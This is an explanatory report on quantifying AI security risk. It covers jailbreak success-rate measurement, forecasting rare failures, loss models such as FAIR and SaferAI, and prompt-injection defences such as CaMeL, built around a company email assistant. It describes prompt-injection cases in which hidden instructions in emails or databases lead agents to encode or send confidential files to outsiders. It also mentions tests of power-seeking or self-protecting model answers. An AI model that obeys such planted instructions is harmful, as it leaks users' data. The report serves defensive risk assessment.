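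Most such figures come from developers testing their own models. Gray Swan has since launched an independent tracker. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that success rates within 15 prompt-injection attacks range from 2.3% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon to 94.3% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

### Jailbreaks that work only some of the time

An attack that succeeds once may fail when repeated. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) observed jailbreak prompts with published success rates around 80% that worked in only about five of ten tries. They proposed a stricter measure, which counts a prompt as successful only if a judge returns a verdict of "harmful" in all k evaluations. They applied it to four attack methods and five open models, using two judges.

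Monteuuis and colleagues found that jailbreak success rates fell by 12 to 24 percentage points when they went from one evaluation to ten. One method, PAIR, fell from 96% to 80%. When they removed the randomness from the judge, the success rate was the same for one evaluation and for ten, so they conclude that the drop came entirely from the judge changing its verdicts. If so, the drop is not evidence that jailbreaks are unreliable. Some of their comparisons used only ten prompts, so one changed verdict moved the rate by ten points.

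Requiring success every time suits an attacker who wants a prompt to reuse or sell. The outsider who writes to the email assistant needs the file only once, so ASR@N is the better measure of that threat. But an inconsistent judge does more damage to ASR@N, because each new attempt is another opportunity for a false alarm. The company's judge wrongly flags 2% of harmless outgoing messages. If it made these mistakes independently, then after 100 attempts on a file that could never leak, it would have reported at least one leak with probability:

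1 − 0.98<sup>100</sup> ≈ 87%

The company therefore must have people read the flagged messages before it counts a file as leaked. The same concern applies to SABER, which predicts what a particular judge will record. For random changes to letters and capitals against Llama 3.1 8B, ASR@1000 was 98% with one of Feng and colleagues' two judges and 88% with the other.

### Forecasting failures that no test has shown

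SABER needs some successes to make an estimate, but the company also worries about failures so rare that its tests may never produce one, such as the assistant sending a contract to the wrong Anna. The assistant handles 5,000 messages a day, or about 1.8 million a year. If each message had a one-in-a-million chance of causing such a mistake, the chance of at least one mistake in a year would be about 84%.

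Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, forecast rare failures from tests much smaller than the eventual use. Their method uses the fact that a model can respond differently to the same input. An input that looks harmless in one run may produce the unwanted behaviour once in 10,000 runs. Jones and colleagues call this chance the input's elicitation probability. It can show how close an input came to causing a failure, even if no failure occurred.

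Their method looks at the highest elicitation probabilities in the test and works out how fast they grow as the number of inputs grows. Write Q(n) for the probability that only one input in n exceeds. Statistical theory about extreme values suggests, under fairly general conditions, that for large n:

−log Q(n) ≈ c × n<sup>−d</sup>

Jones and colleagues estimate the constants c and d by fitting a straight line, on suitable axes, to the ten highest probabilities in the test. They then extend the line.

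Suppose the company tests 1,000 messages. One in 100 has an elicitation probability above one in a million, and one in 1,000 has a probability above one in 10,000. Ignoring the minus signs, the natural logarithms of these probabilities are 13.8 and 9.2, so a tenfold increase in the number of messages multiplies the value by two thirds. If this pattern continues, the next two values are 6.1 and 4.1. The company should then expect the worst of 10,000 messages to cause the failure about once in 460 runs, and the worst of 100,000 messages about once in 60 runs.

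In the main experiment, a language model wrote 100,000 requests for dangerous information about each of 19 chemical and biological substances. Jones and colleagues used test sets of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. For comparison, they fitted a bell curve to the scores of the whole test set, including the many ordinary requests that are of little use for predicting the extremes.

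| What they forecast | Typical error when extending the tail | Typical error with the bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability | Factor of 50 | Factor of 250 |
| Share of requests above a set probability | Factor of 6 to 7 | Factor of 2,000 to 11,000 |
| Chance of at least one failure, from 1,000 test requests | Factor of 20 | Factor of 300 |

(These factors are conversions of the average errors that Jones and colleagues give on a logarithmic scale.)

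The probabilities range over many powers of ten, so a forecast that is off by a factor of 50 can still be useful. The forecast of the highest probability was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time, while the bell curve's forecast was too low 72% of the time. A company would still be unwise to treat such a forecast as more precise than an order-of-magnitude estimate.

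Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific sentence, which a computer can calculate directly from the model. A real failure can take many forms, so estimating its probability means running each input many times and counting the failures. In a smaller experiment of this kind, with 10,000 requests per substance, the forecasts correctly predicted 75% of the time whether the highest probability would exceed one half.

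Jones and colleagues also applied the method to failures that involve no attacker. They had a model write 100,000 system prompts for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine, and measured how likely each prompt made the tested model to choose a power-seeking or self-protecting answer to multiple-choice questions. The method's forecasts of the highest probability were off by an average of 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for forecasts based on the bell curve. They acknowledge that answers to multiple-choice questions may not show what a model would do in its actual work.

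Jones and colleagues describe their forecasting range as up to three orders of magnitude, or a thousand times as many inputs as in the test. Some of their forecasts of the chance of at least one failure went further, from 100 requests to 500,000. To cover a year, the company would have to extrapolate from 1,000 messages to 1.8 million, a little more than three orders of magnitude. It would also need to run each message many times or find a supplier willing to share the model's probabilities.

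### What breaks the extrapolations

Both methods assume that future attempts will resemble the measured ones. Sending many copies of one email may amount to a single attempt, in which case the formula overstates the attacker's progress. An attacker who adapts after each failure does better than the formula predicts, because SABER models repeated sampling from one fixed attack method.

The set of goals can change too. Feng and colleagues stress that α and β are specific to a particular set of requests and a particular way of attacking them. If the company connects the assistant to a second archive, it adds files that an attacker has an unknown chance of getting, and some may be easy to get. Jones and colleagues' forecasts have a similar limit, because they assume that the inputs in use come from the same source as those in the test.

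Account bans and other countermeasures help the company. Anthropic notes in the Opus 5 card that repeated attempts raise an attacker's chance of detection. Suppose each email has a 1% chance of getting the file and a 2% chance of alerting somebody who then blocks the outsider for good. However many emails the outsider sends, the attack succeeds at most about a third of the time, whereas under the formula for equal chances the probability of success would approach 100%. Blocking, like a limit on queries, helps much less if the outsider keeps changing addresses or practises on a private copy.

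A new attack method undermines a forecast the most, because it replaces the whole distribution of success chances. From 100 attempts per request, Feng and colleagues predicted that the trained attacker would break 74% of the requests to GPT-4.1-mini in 1,000 attempts, and it broke 75%. But another method, in which a reasoning model rewrites requests according to various strategies, broke 84% of the same requests in 20 attempts. A forecaster who knew only the first method would have predicted its success accurately but badly underestimated the danger.

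New attack methods keep appearing. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an automated attacker that the company trained because its latest models had saturated the commonly used robustness tests. Anthropic retired one of its prompt-injection benchmarks for the same reason. A low ASR@N on an old test may mean only that its attacks are out of date. The company with the email assistant should record the attack method and its date next to every ASR@N, and measure a new curve when a new method appears instead of extending the old one.

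## Turning attack success into an estimate of harm

An attack success rate (ASR) measures only part of the risk, because it leaves out how often attacks happen and how much harm a successful one does. The email assistant could have an ASR of 50% and do no harm if nobody attacked it. Even at an ASR of 0.1%, a single successful attack could ruin the company if it exposed every customer's data.

Suppose the company expects 20 campaigns against the assistant each year. In each campaign, an outsider sends 100 emails asking for the same confidential file, chosen at random. With the company's 1% success rate per email, the outsider gets the file in 63% of campaigns if all files are equally easy to get, and in 22% if the chances are as uneven as in the earlier example. Suppose also that each successful campaign costs the company $50,000 in investigations, legal fees and lost business. These figures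 are enough for a rough estimate of the risk, but many organisations would rate the threat on a coloured grid instead.

### Colours and scores

A risk matrix sorts threats by likelihood and severity and gives each combination a colour. The company might use this one:

| Chance in a year | Loss under $100,000 | Loss of $100,000 to $1 million | Loss over $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 50% | Amber | Red | Red |
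| 10% to 50% | Green | Amber | Red |
| Under 10% | Green | Amber | Amber |

A threat's expected loss is the probability that it occurs multiplied by the loss it would cause. In this matrix, every red threat has a higher expected loss than every green one, so the matrix can be used for a first sort of the threats. A manager can also read it in seconds.

An amber threat can have a much larger expected loss than a red one. Suppose laptop theft has a 51% chance each year of costing the company $110,000, while a ransomware attack, in which criminals lock its files and demand payment, has a 9% chance of costing $20 million. Laptop theft is red and ransomware is amber, so the company would deal with laptop theft first. But the expected annual loss is about $56,000 from laptop theft and $1.8 million from ransomware, which is about 32 times as much.

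Moving the boundaries would correct this comparison but make others wrong. Louis Anthony Cox, a risk analyst, argued in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008) that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, perhaps less than 10%. If frequent harms tend to be small and rare ones large, as with the laptops and the ransomware, choosing by colour can be worse than choosing at random.

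The colour can also depend on how the threat is phrased. At a 22% success rate, the company is almost certain to lose at least one file in a year. The threat is amber if it is phrased as "at least one leak", because one leak costs $50,000, but red if it is phrased as a year's leaks, because together they cost about $217,000. A safeguard that halved the success rate would leave "at least one leak" amber, because the chance of that would still be about 90%. *Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance* (Huwyler, 2025) cites research that found that risk matrices give arbitrary and inconsistent results.

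Replacing colours with numbers doesn't help if the numbers are only ranks. Some organisations rate likelihood and impact from 1 to 5 and multiply the two. Suppose each step on either scale stands for a tenfold increase. A threat rated 1 for likelihood and 5 for impact then has the same expected loss as one rated 3 for both, but the first scores 5 and the second scores 9. The analyst should have added the ranks, which would have given both threats a score of 6.

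A more careful method, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), scores the severity of a software flaw from 0 to 10 using fixed questions, such as whether the attacker needs an account. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which grew out of a workshop with 22 experts, describes CVSS as a standard vocabulary for the severity of individual flaws. OWASP is developing a counterpart for AI, the AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS), which focuses on agents for now.

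Such scores help a security team with 300 flaws and time to fix 30 decide which to fix. But a score of 8 doesn't mean twice the harm of a score of 4, and multiplying a score by the number of attacks doesn't give a loss. Suppose the same flaw exists in the live email assistant and in a test copy that holds only invented files. Both get the same base CVSS score, though a leak from the test copy would do no harm. CVSS lets users adjust a score to their own circumstances, but the adjusted score is still a position on a scale, not a number of leaks or dollars.

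### From campaigns to dollars

Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR) is a method for estimating losses from attacks on computer systems. Jackson and colleagues consider it the most mature earlier attempt to quantify such risks as an insurer would. In its simplest form, it multiplies three factors:

expected yearly loss = threat event frequency × vulnerability × loss magnitude

The threat event frequency is how often somebody attacks, here 20 campaigns a year. "Vulnerability" in FAIR is a probability, the chance that an attack causes a loss, and not a weakness as in the NIST definition. It is 21.7% for the assistant with uneven chances, before rounding to 22%. Multiplying the first two factors gives 4.3 successful campaigns a year, and the loss magnitude is $50,000 for each. The results depend heavily on the assumptions:

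| Assumption | Campaigns a year | Chance of success per campaign | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some files are much easier to get | 20 | 21.7% | $217,000 |
| All files are equally easy to get | 20 | 63.4% | $634,000 |
| Few campaigns | 5 | 21.7% | $54,000 |
| Many campaigns | 80 | 21.7% | $868,000 |
| Attackers adapt to the defence | 20 | 95% | $950,000 |

The estimate changes by a factor of 16 as the number of campaigns goes from 5 to 80, but only by a factor of about four as the success rate goes from 21.7% to 95%. The company has so far measured only the success rate. It would now probably learn more from searching its old mail for attacks than from sending the assistant another thousand test emails.

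The factors must also refer to the same unit. An analyst who multiplied 20 campaigns by the 1% success rate for a single email would get a yearly loss of $10,000, less than a twentieth of the first estimate in the table. If outsiders asked for a different file in each of their 100 emails, they would get one file per campaign on average, and at $50,000 a file, the expected loss would be $1 million.

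The $50,000 has to be an average over the files that leak, not over all the files the company holds. Suppose half the files are old delivery schedules worth $5,000 each and half are contracts worth $95,000. The average file is worth $50,000. But if nine out of ten leaks are schedules, the average leak costs $14,000 and the expected yearly loss falls from $217,000 to about $61,000.

A single multiplication gives only an average. To see how much losses could vary, a FAIR analyst gives each factor a range of plausible values and simulates many years, a technique called Monte Carlo simulation. For the email assistant, one simulated year might go like this:

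1. Draw a number of campaigns from the plausible range, say 12.
2. Draw a chance of success, say 30%.
3. Let chance decide each campaign. Perhaps four succeed.
4. Draw a cost for each success, say $15,000, $20,000, $35,000 and $90,000, and add them up to get $160,000.

After simulating thousands of years, the analyst can calculate, for example, the share of years in which the company's total losses exceed $500,000.

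The estimate of annual losses is uncertain partly because of chance and partly because the company doesn't know how many campaigns it will face. If it knew it would face exactly 20 a year, each with a 21.7% chance of success, and each success cost $50,000, about 90% of years would bring two to seven successes, or losses of $100,000 to $350,000. When the number of campaigns is unknown, the range is $54,000 to $868,000.

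A simulation can still give the wrong estimate if it draws each factor independently. Attackers talk to each other, so an assistant that is easy to fool will probably attract more campaigns. Suppose 5 campaigns with a 21.7% success rate and 80 campaigns with a 63.4% success rate are equally likely. The expected loss is about $1.3 million, but an analyst who used the average number of campaigns and the average success rate would get only $0.9 million. Jackson and colleagues warn that some FAIR-style models treat factors as independent or only weakly related.

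### Average years and bad years

Suppose the company also has a program that pays its suppliers. In 95% of years the program causes no loss, in 4% it causes a loss of $1 million, and in 1% a loss of $20 million. The average is $240,000 a year:

0.95 × $0 + 0.04 × $1 million + 0.01 × $20 million = $240,000

That is close to the assistant's $217,000, but a company that can absorb $217,000 every year might not survive a loss of $20 million.

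Financial analysts have two common measures for bad years. The 95% value at risk is the loss that the company will not exceed in 95% of years. For the payment program it is zero, because the losses happen only in the other 5%. Expected shortfall is the average loss in the worst years. In the worst 5% of years, the payment program loses an average of $4.8 million:

(0.04 × $1 million + 0.01 × $20 million) / 0.05 = $4.8 million

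If the assistant faces exactly 20 campaigns a year, each with a 21.7% chance of success, its losses in the worst 5% of years average only about $420,000. Expected shortfall therefore distinguishes between two systems with similar average losses.

Huwyler gives the 95% value at risk as an example of how to set a financial reserve for AI risks, but that rule would set the payment program's reserve at zero.

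Expected shortfall also has a weakness, because it depends on the rarest events. If the $20 million loss happens in 0.5% of years and the $1 million loss in 4.5%, the worst 5% of years average $2.9 million. If the large loss happens in 2% of years and the small one in 3%, the average is $8.6 million. The company would need centuries of records to tell these cases apart, so it should report the range.

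### Risk models for severe misuse

In the example, the outsider attacks the company through its own AI system. Developers of the most capable models also have to consider people who use a model to attack somebody else, and some laws now require them to assess this risk. A developer can't estimate this harm from its own records, because most of it would fall on people outside the company and the worst cases haven't happened.

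Nuclear engineers faced a similar problem and developed probabilistic risk assessment. Large reactor accidents are too rare to count, so engineers break them down into smaller failures whose probability they can estimate, such as a stuck valve or a power cut. A fault tree traces an accident back to the combinations of failures that could cause it, while an event tree traces one failure forward to its possible outcomes. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Reactor Safety Study of 1975 was the first large-scale use of both.

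Anna Katariina Wisakanto and colleagues adapted this approach to AI in 2025. According to Jackson and colleagues, their method starts from a structured list of a system's capabilities, its knowledge, what it can act on and the areas of life it could affect. Assessors trace paths from these to harms, and also work backwards from the harms. They then assign each path a band of likelihood and a band of severity, and write down their assumptions. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, quote the formula for likelihood:

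P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse, if it exists) × P(harm, if misused)

If these three probabilities were 50%, 10% and 1%, the scenario would have a probability of one in 2,000. The bands have numerical limits, so two assessors can check whether they mean the same thing by "unlikely". The result is still a matrix, though, and if each band covers a factor of ten, two threats in the same cell can differ almost a hundredfold in expected harm.

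Murray, Barrett and their co-authors work at SaferAI, a research organisation, and try to estimate the numbers themselves. Their method, published in December 2025, has six steps:

1. Choose scenarios, each of which combines an attacker, a target and a kind of attack. For cyber attacks, the lists they used allow 560 combinations, so they keep a small number that are realistic, common in the past or likely to become worse with AI.
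2. Break each scenario down into the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage from a success.
3. Estimate these numbers for a world in which attackers get no useful help from AI, using past incidents and expert review.
4. Choose indicators of what an AI system can do, which at present means mostly benchmark scores.
5. Ask experts how each number would change if attackers had an AI system with a certain score.
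6. Combine the answers in a Monte Carlo simulation.

The structure resembles FAIR's, with more detail on the chance of success. An attack may require ten steps, such as getting into a network and then moving through it. If each step has a 90% chance of success once the earlier ones have worked, the whole attack succeeds 35% of the time (0.9<sup>10</sup>). If AI raised each chance to 95%, the attack would succeed 60% of the time, so modest help at every step can greatly increase the overall chance. Where attackers have several independent routes, the method calculates the chance that at least one works. For two routes with chances of 30% and 20%, that is 1 − 0.7 × 0.8, or 44%.

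*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to nine kinds of cyber attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. It used two benchmarks of 40 tasks each. Cybench contains puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench contains real software flaws for which companies had offered rewards.

In seven of the nine scenarios, the estimated harm was higher if attackers used the best AI of October 2025 than if they had no useful AI. The estimate increased the most for phishing by amateurs. None of the four factors was the main cause across all scenarios, so a developer that monitored only the chance of success would miss much of the increase.

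These models assume that attackers can use all of the AI system's capabilities, as if it had no safeguards. Murray and colleagues suggest adding a factor for the chance that an attacker gets unrestricted access. A jailbreak success rate would help estimate this factor. For a persistent attacker, the right rate is ASR@N, not the single-attempt rate. If attackers can download an equally capable model and remove its safeguards, the factor may be close to one whatever the developer does.

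### Asking experts for the missing numbers

Nobody has data on how a Cybench score affects the number of ransomware gangs, so SaferAI asked experts. It followed a procedure called IDEA, for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate". Each expert first worked alone and gave four numbers per question: a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay in that range. The experts then discussed their answers in an online workshop led by people with strong forecasting records and gave a second set of estimates.

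A typical question is what a criminal group could do with an AI system that can just about solve a given benchmark task. Pairing ten factors with five tasks makes 50 such questions for one scenario, and answering them can take an expert up to a month of part-time work. SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and the nine who agreed to take part covered only one scenario, in which a criminal group attacks a small business with ransomware.

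To combine the answers, SaferAI fits a curve to each expert's numbers. For quantities such as the number of attackers, it uses a curve whose mean is:

(lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6

The company could treat its own guess about campaigns this way, with a lowest value of 5, a most likely value of 20 and a highest value of 80. The mean is then 27.5 campaigns, which raises the expected yearly loss from $217,000 to about $298,000. Using only the most likely value gives too low an estimate, because the number of campaigns could be much higher than 20 but not much lower.

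Each run of the simulation takes all its numbers from one expert. An expert who expects many attackers may also expect large losses, and mixing different experts' answers within a run would partly cancel out such views.

The experts disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage, than about probabilities, and their disagreement about quantities grew as the benchmark tasks became harder. This may only be because a probability can't exceed 1, while a number of attackers has no upper limit. One expert apparently ignored the figure for a world without AI and gave an estimate a third as large. Another gave the same answer for every task.

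Murray and colleagues also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their estimates were far from the group's average, as they arguably should. The correlation between range width and distance from the average was 0.38 on average, but it varied from 0.08 to 0.8 between experts. For some experts, then, stated uncertainty is a poor indicator of how much they disagree with their colleagues.

For the other eight scenarios, SaferAI used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to play five cybersecurity experts with different backgrounds. On the ransomware scenario, where a comparison was possible, the model's probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but its quantities were up to 70% lower. These differences compound when quantities are multiplied, so three that are each 70% lower give a product about 97% lower. In some cases, the humans' estimates of the increase in total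 risk were more than ten times the model's.

The simulated experts may also explain why the estimated harm unexpectedly fell in two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware against large firms, when attackers used AI. They argued that the AI tools of the time could mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. But they also gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than in the estimates without AI, which alone lowers the mean. In the company's example, replacing a range of 5 to 80 campaigns with one of 10 to 30 reduces the mean from 27.5 to 20, even though the most likely value stays at 20. Part of the fall in estimated harm therefore probably came from the shape of the ranges rather than from a belief that AI makes attackers less dangerous.

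SaferAI tested parts of its method. It secretly changed three of the 12 probabilities in a scenario, and the reasons given for them, then sent the scenario to an expert for review. The expert objected to all three. The simulated experts correctly identified which benchmark tasks were harder, and their estimates changed in sensible directions when the attacker became more skilled or the target better defended. When compared with human experts, their answers closely followed the trends of one group but not those of a second.

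These tests show that reviewers notice some errors and that the simulated experts are fairly consistent. None of the tests compares an estimate with the harm attackers later caused. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions at this stage.

### Bayesian networks

SaferAI organises each scenario as a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects. Each item has a probability for every combination of its direct causes. The main advantage over a plain list of factors is that the network can show one cause affecting several steps.

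Suppose an attack has two steps and half of all attackers are skilled. Skilled attackers succeed at each step 90% of the time and unskilled ones 10% of the time. Each step then succeeds 50% of the time overall, and an analyst who treated the steps as independent would estimate the chance of completing both at 25%. The correct answer is:

0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 41%

A defender can also update the network with new evidence. If they see an attacker complete the first step, the chance that the attacker is skilled rises from 50% to 90%, and the chance that the attacker completes the second step rises from 50% to 82%.

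*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) proposes Bayesian networks for judging whether a threat has crossed a level that calls for action, such as delaying a model's release. The framework covers attacks and also defences, which SaferAI's models mostly leave out. However, the arrows in a standard network can't form a loop, so it can't directly represent attackers and defenders repeatedly responding to each other. The number of probabilities needed also grows quickly with the number of causes. An item with ten yes-or-no causes needs one for each of their 1,024 combinations, and for new kinds of attack, experts would have to supply most of these probabilities.

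### Unlisted failures, missing data and false precision

In a workshop paper, Jackson and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that methods from nuclear engineering can work for AI. The first is that a general-purpose AI system works in open-ended settings and can fail in ways nobody has described, whereas engineers can specify most of the ways a reactor might fail because its parts have known functions and operating limits.

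A model that covers nine scenarios therefore leaves out the harm from every other scenario. Participants at the workshop suggested that many current models give only a lower bound on risk, which can show that a system is too dangerous but not that it is safe. The company's $217,000 figure has the same limit, because it covers only outsiders who send email and leaves out, for instance, a contract sent to the wrong Anna.

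Missing data is a separate problem that affects even the scenarios analysts have thought of. Benchmarks show whether an AI system can do something, not how often people will use it to cause harm. Victims often keep attacks quiet, and incident reports seldom record whether the attacker used AI. *Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs*, by the Centre for the Governance of AI, concludes that figures on cybercrime are too incomplete to directly show a gradual increase caused by AI. As more attackers use AI, it will also become harder to estimate how much harm they would have done without it.

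Analysts fill these gaps with expert opinion, which Jackson and colleagues regard as partly a way to make up for poor measurements. They also see a risk of circular reasoning when the experts are language models, because the estimates then come from the same kind of system that is being assessed.

A detailed model built on weak data can look more accurate than it is. Analysts often assume factors are independent, but an AI system that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at hiding it. Five factors have 10 possible correlations between pairs, and ten have 45. Estimating all of them may add more uncertainty than it removes, so some workshop participants preferred simple models with wide ranges.

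Validation is the hardest problem. An insurer can check a flood model against records of past floods, but there are no such records for AI catastrophes that haven't happened, and the model is meant to help prevent them. Researchers can test parts of a model, for example by predicting how much better novice hackers will do with an AI system and then running the experiment. SaferAI hopes to register such predictions in advance. One of its models predicts a substantial rise in one kind of ransomware attack once AI can solve all of BountyBench, and security firms should be able to see whether that happens.

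A commenter on *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, a LessWrong post, argues that multiplying the numbers of attackers and attempts by the chance of success and the damage may tell us less than asking experts to estimate the total damage directly. For instance, the number of attacks could rise sharply once an attack becomes very profitable, and a simple product wouldn't account for this. Murray and colleagues concede part of the point, because their models don't link the number of attackers to the chance of success. They also acknowledge that their method probably underestimates risks where rare disasters cause much of the harm, and they recommend modelling those separately.

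Quantifying harm is useful even if the totals are wrong. Murray and colleagues argue that published numbers let experts find exactly where they disagree. Two people who both call the risk "significant" may not notice that one expects 20 campaigns a year against the email assistant and the other expects 80. If they state those numbers, they can look for evidence about how many campaigns to expect.

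Rough models can also produce the same priorities even when their totals differ. Halving the assistant's success rate prevents more loss than cutting the cost of each leak by a third, whether the company faces 5 campaigns or 80. Jackson and colleagues recommend building several models with different assumptions, as climate scientists do, and noting which conclusions hold in all of them.

Sometimes the analysis is useful before anyone adds numbers. GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI Enabled Computer Worms* examined how AI could help attackers build self-spreading programs like WannaCry and NotPetya, which destroyed data around the world in 2017. The main obstacle it identified was finding rare flaws that let a program take over widely used software without anyone clicking on anything. Developers can directly test an AI system's ability to find such flaws without agreeing on how many worms to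 expect.

Separate factors also make it easier to learn from mistakes. Suppose the company finds after a year that it faced 70 campaigns and lost four files, at a cost of $200,000. An expert who had guessed only the total, at $217,000, would look almost exactly right. By comparing each factor with its estimate, the company could see that it had greatly underestimated the number of attacks and overestimated their success, and that the two errors had largely cancelled out.

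## Deciding what to do with the estimate and when to revise it

Suppose the company will accept an expected loss of up to $300,000 a year from leaks through its email assistant. The assistant passes if some files are much easier to get than others, because the expected loss is then $217,000, but it fails if all files are equally easy to get, because the expected loss is then $634,000. The company can run another test to find out which figure is closer to the truth, or change the assistant so that a successful attack does less harm.

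### When another test is worth its cost

A test with one email per file can't tell uneven chances from equal ones, so the testers have to ask for the same files many times. With 20 campaigns a year and a cost of $50,000 per leak, the company can tolerate a success rate of 30% per campaign:

$300,000 / (20 × $50,000) = 30%

The testers could therefore choose 30 files at random, send 100 emails for each and count the files that leak at least once. They should expect about 19 if all files are equally likely to leak, and six or seven if the chances are as uneven as in the earlier example. If the company treats a count of 13 or more as a sign of equal chances, it will confuse these two cases less than 1% of the time. A result close to 30% would be less clear. If nine of the 30 files leaked, the 95% confidence interval for the true share would run from about 15% to 49%, so the testers would have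 to try more files.

The test result affects the decision only if there are between 10 and 27 campaigns a year. With nine or fewer, the assistant passes even if all files are equally easy to get, and with 28 or more it fails even if the chances are uneven. The company's best guess is 20, but it considers anything from 5 to 80 plausible, so it should search its old mail for past attacks before it pays for the test. Trying different numbers of campaigns is a simple form of sensitivity analysis, which means changing one input at a time to see how much the estimate changes. Jackson and colleagues note that an inaccurate input may matter less if large changes in it hardly affect the estimate.

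The company also needs to know how much the test is worth. Suppose a stricter version of the assistant would cut leak losses by 90% but cost $250,000 a year, mostly because it completes fewer tasks. Suppose also that the company thinks the chances are as likely to be uneven as equal.

| Choice | Yearly cost if chances are uneven | Yearly cost if chances are equal | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the current assistant | $217,000 | $634,000 | $425,500 |
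| Switch to the stricter version | $271,700 | $313,400 | $292,600 |
| Test first, then choose the cheaper one | $217,000 | $313,400 | $265,200 |

Without a test, the company should switch. Testing first saves about $27,000 on average in the first year, so a test that costs $10,000 is worth buying and one that costs $80,000 probably isn't. If the company were already 99% sure that the chances are uneven, the test would be worth only about $3,000. If the stricter version cost only $150,000 a year, the test would be worth nothing, because the company should switch in both cases.

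Passing the threshold is weaker evidence than it looks. Jackson and colleagues suggest that enforcing a threshold may require cautious assumptions and upper-bound estimates, while rougher figures may be enough to choose between safeguards. The $217,000 estimate is not an upper bound, because it leaves out accidents and assumes that attackers don't adapt to the filter. The estimate for adaptive attackers was $950,000, and the company can't lower it by measuring more carefully.

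### Limiting what a successful attack can do

The simplest way to limit the harm is to take away permissions. If employees never ask the assistant about old contracts, the company can remove the assistant's access to them. Even an attacker who fully controlled the assistant, including by a method nobody has invented yet, could not then make it send those files. If the old contracts account for half of the expected loss, removing access cuts the $634,000 to $317,000 and the $950,000 to $475,000, provided that outsiders don't ask for other files instead.

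Tight permissions take work to maintain. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, about its programming assistant, describes a sandbox (an isolated environment that limits what a program can reach) as safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure it for each new capability.

The company can also separate untrusted text from actions. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, start from the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any action with harmful consequences. They describe six designs, which would work roughly like this in the email assistant:

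| Design | How the assistant would work | What a hostile email could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | Nothing, but the assistant couldn't summarise mail either |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of actions before it opens any mail | Change the contents of a message that was already in the plan |
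| Map-reduce | A separate, isolated model reads each email and may answer only, say, "invoice" or "not an invoice" | Get itself sorted wrongly |
| Dual model | One model plans and uses tools but never sees the mail, and another reads the mail but has no tools | Change the text that the reading model produces |
| Code, then execute | The planning model writes a short program that calls tools and reading models | Change the text that passes through the program |
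| Context minimisation | The system deletes the user's request before the model writes its answer | Much the same as before, because this design guards against hostile users |

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues argue for these trade-offs but don't measure them. One of their cases is an email and calendar assistant much like the company's. They expect planning ahead to make it only slightly less useful, because incoming mail should rarely determine which actions it takes. Planning ahead is weakest when the assistant replies to the attacker. When an employee types "answer the supplier's question about delivery dates", the plan properly includes searching the files and writing to the supplier. If the supplier's email contains a hidden instruction, the assistant may also search for something else and encode what it finds in the reply.

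### What CaMeL prevents and what it costs

CaMeL, a "code, then execute" system, can also restrict where data goes. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) explains that CaMeL's planning model sees only the user's request and writes a program from it. A second model processes the untrusted text. The software that runs the program tracks where every piece of data came from and checks security rules before each tool call. The company could forbid the assistant to send anything derived from a confidential file to someone who isn't allowed to read that file. Encoding a contract wouldn't get around this rule, because the encoded version still derives from the contract.

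Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL in systems where one agent hands parts of a task to others. Across 949 attacked tasks on each of five models, the average attack success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL and 0.2% when every agent used it. Nearly all the successes without CaMeL came from two older models, GPT-4.1 (36.1%) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (24.6%). Even without CaMeL, GPT-5.5 resisted every attack, so its results can't show how much CaMeL adds. The attacks also came from a benchmark and didn't adapt to the defence. A better reason to trust CaMeL is that the model that plans the actions never reads the attacker's text.

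On a separate set of 112 multi-step tasks, CaMeL lowered the share of tasks completed by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. The company's employees would have to do the failed tasks themselves, and the $250,000 in the example represents this kind of cost. The actual cost could be higher, because Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL without any rules about where data may go. The company would need such a rule to stop leaks in replies, and the rule would probably block some legitimate messages too.

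The few attacks that still succeeded all exploited the handover between agents, because each agent was protected separately and the system as a whole was not. In a demonstration, a user asked for a summary of job applicants to be sent to a colleague named Julie. The database contained a hidden instruction to email the data to an outside address. The coordinating agent didn't obey the instruction, but it pasted the summary containing it into a request to the agent that sends messages. That agent treated the whole request as coming from its user and sent the extra email.

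The team's extended version passes instructions and data between agents through separate channels. No attack succeeded against it, but it completed about three percentage points fewer tasks than ordinary CaMeL. If the company splits its assistant into one agent that reads mail and another that sends it, the old guarantee may no longer hold.

### What human approval is worth

Suppose an employee has to approve every outgoing message that contains confidential material. If approval stops 90% of the harmful messages, the expected loss falls from $217,000 to about $22,000.

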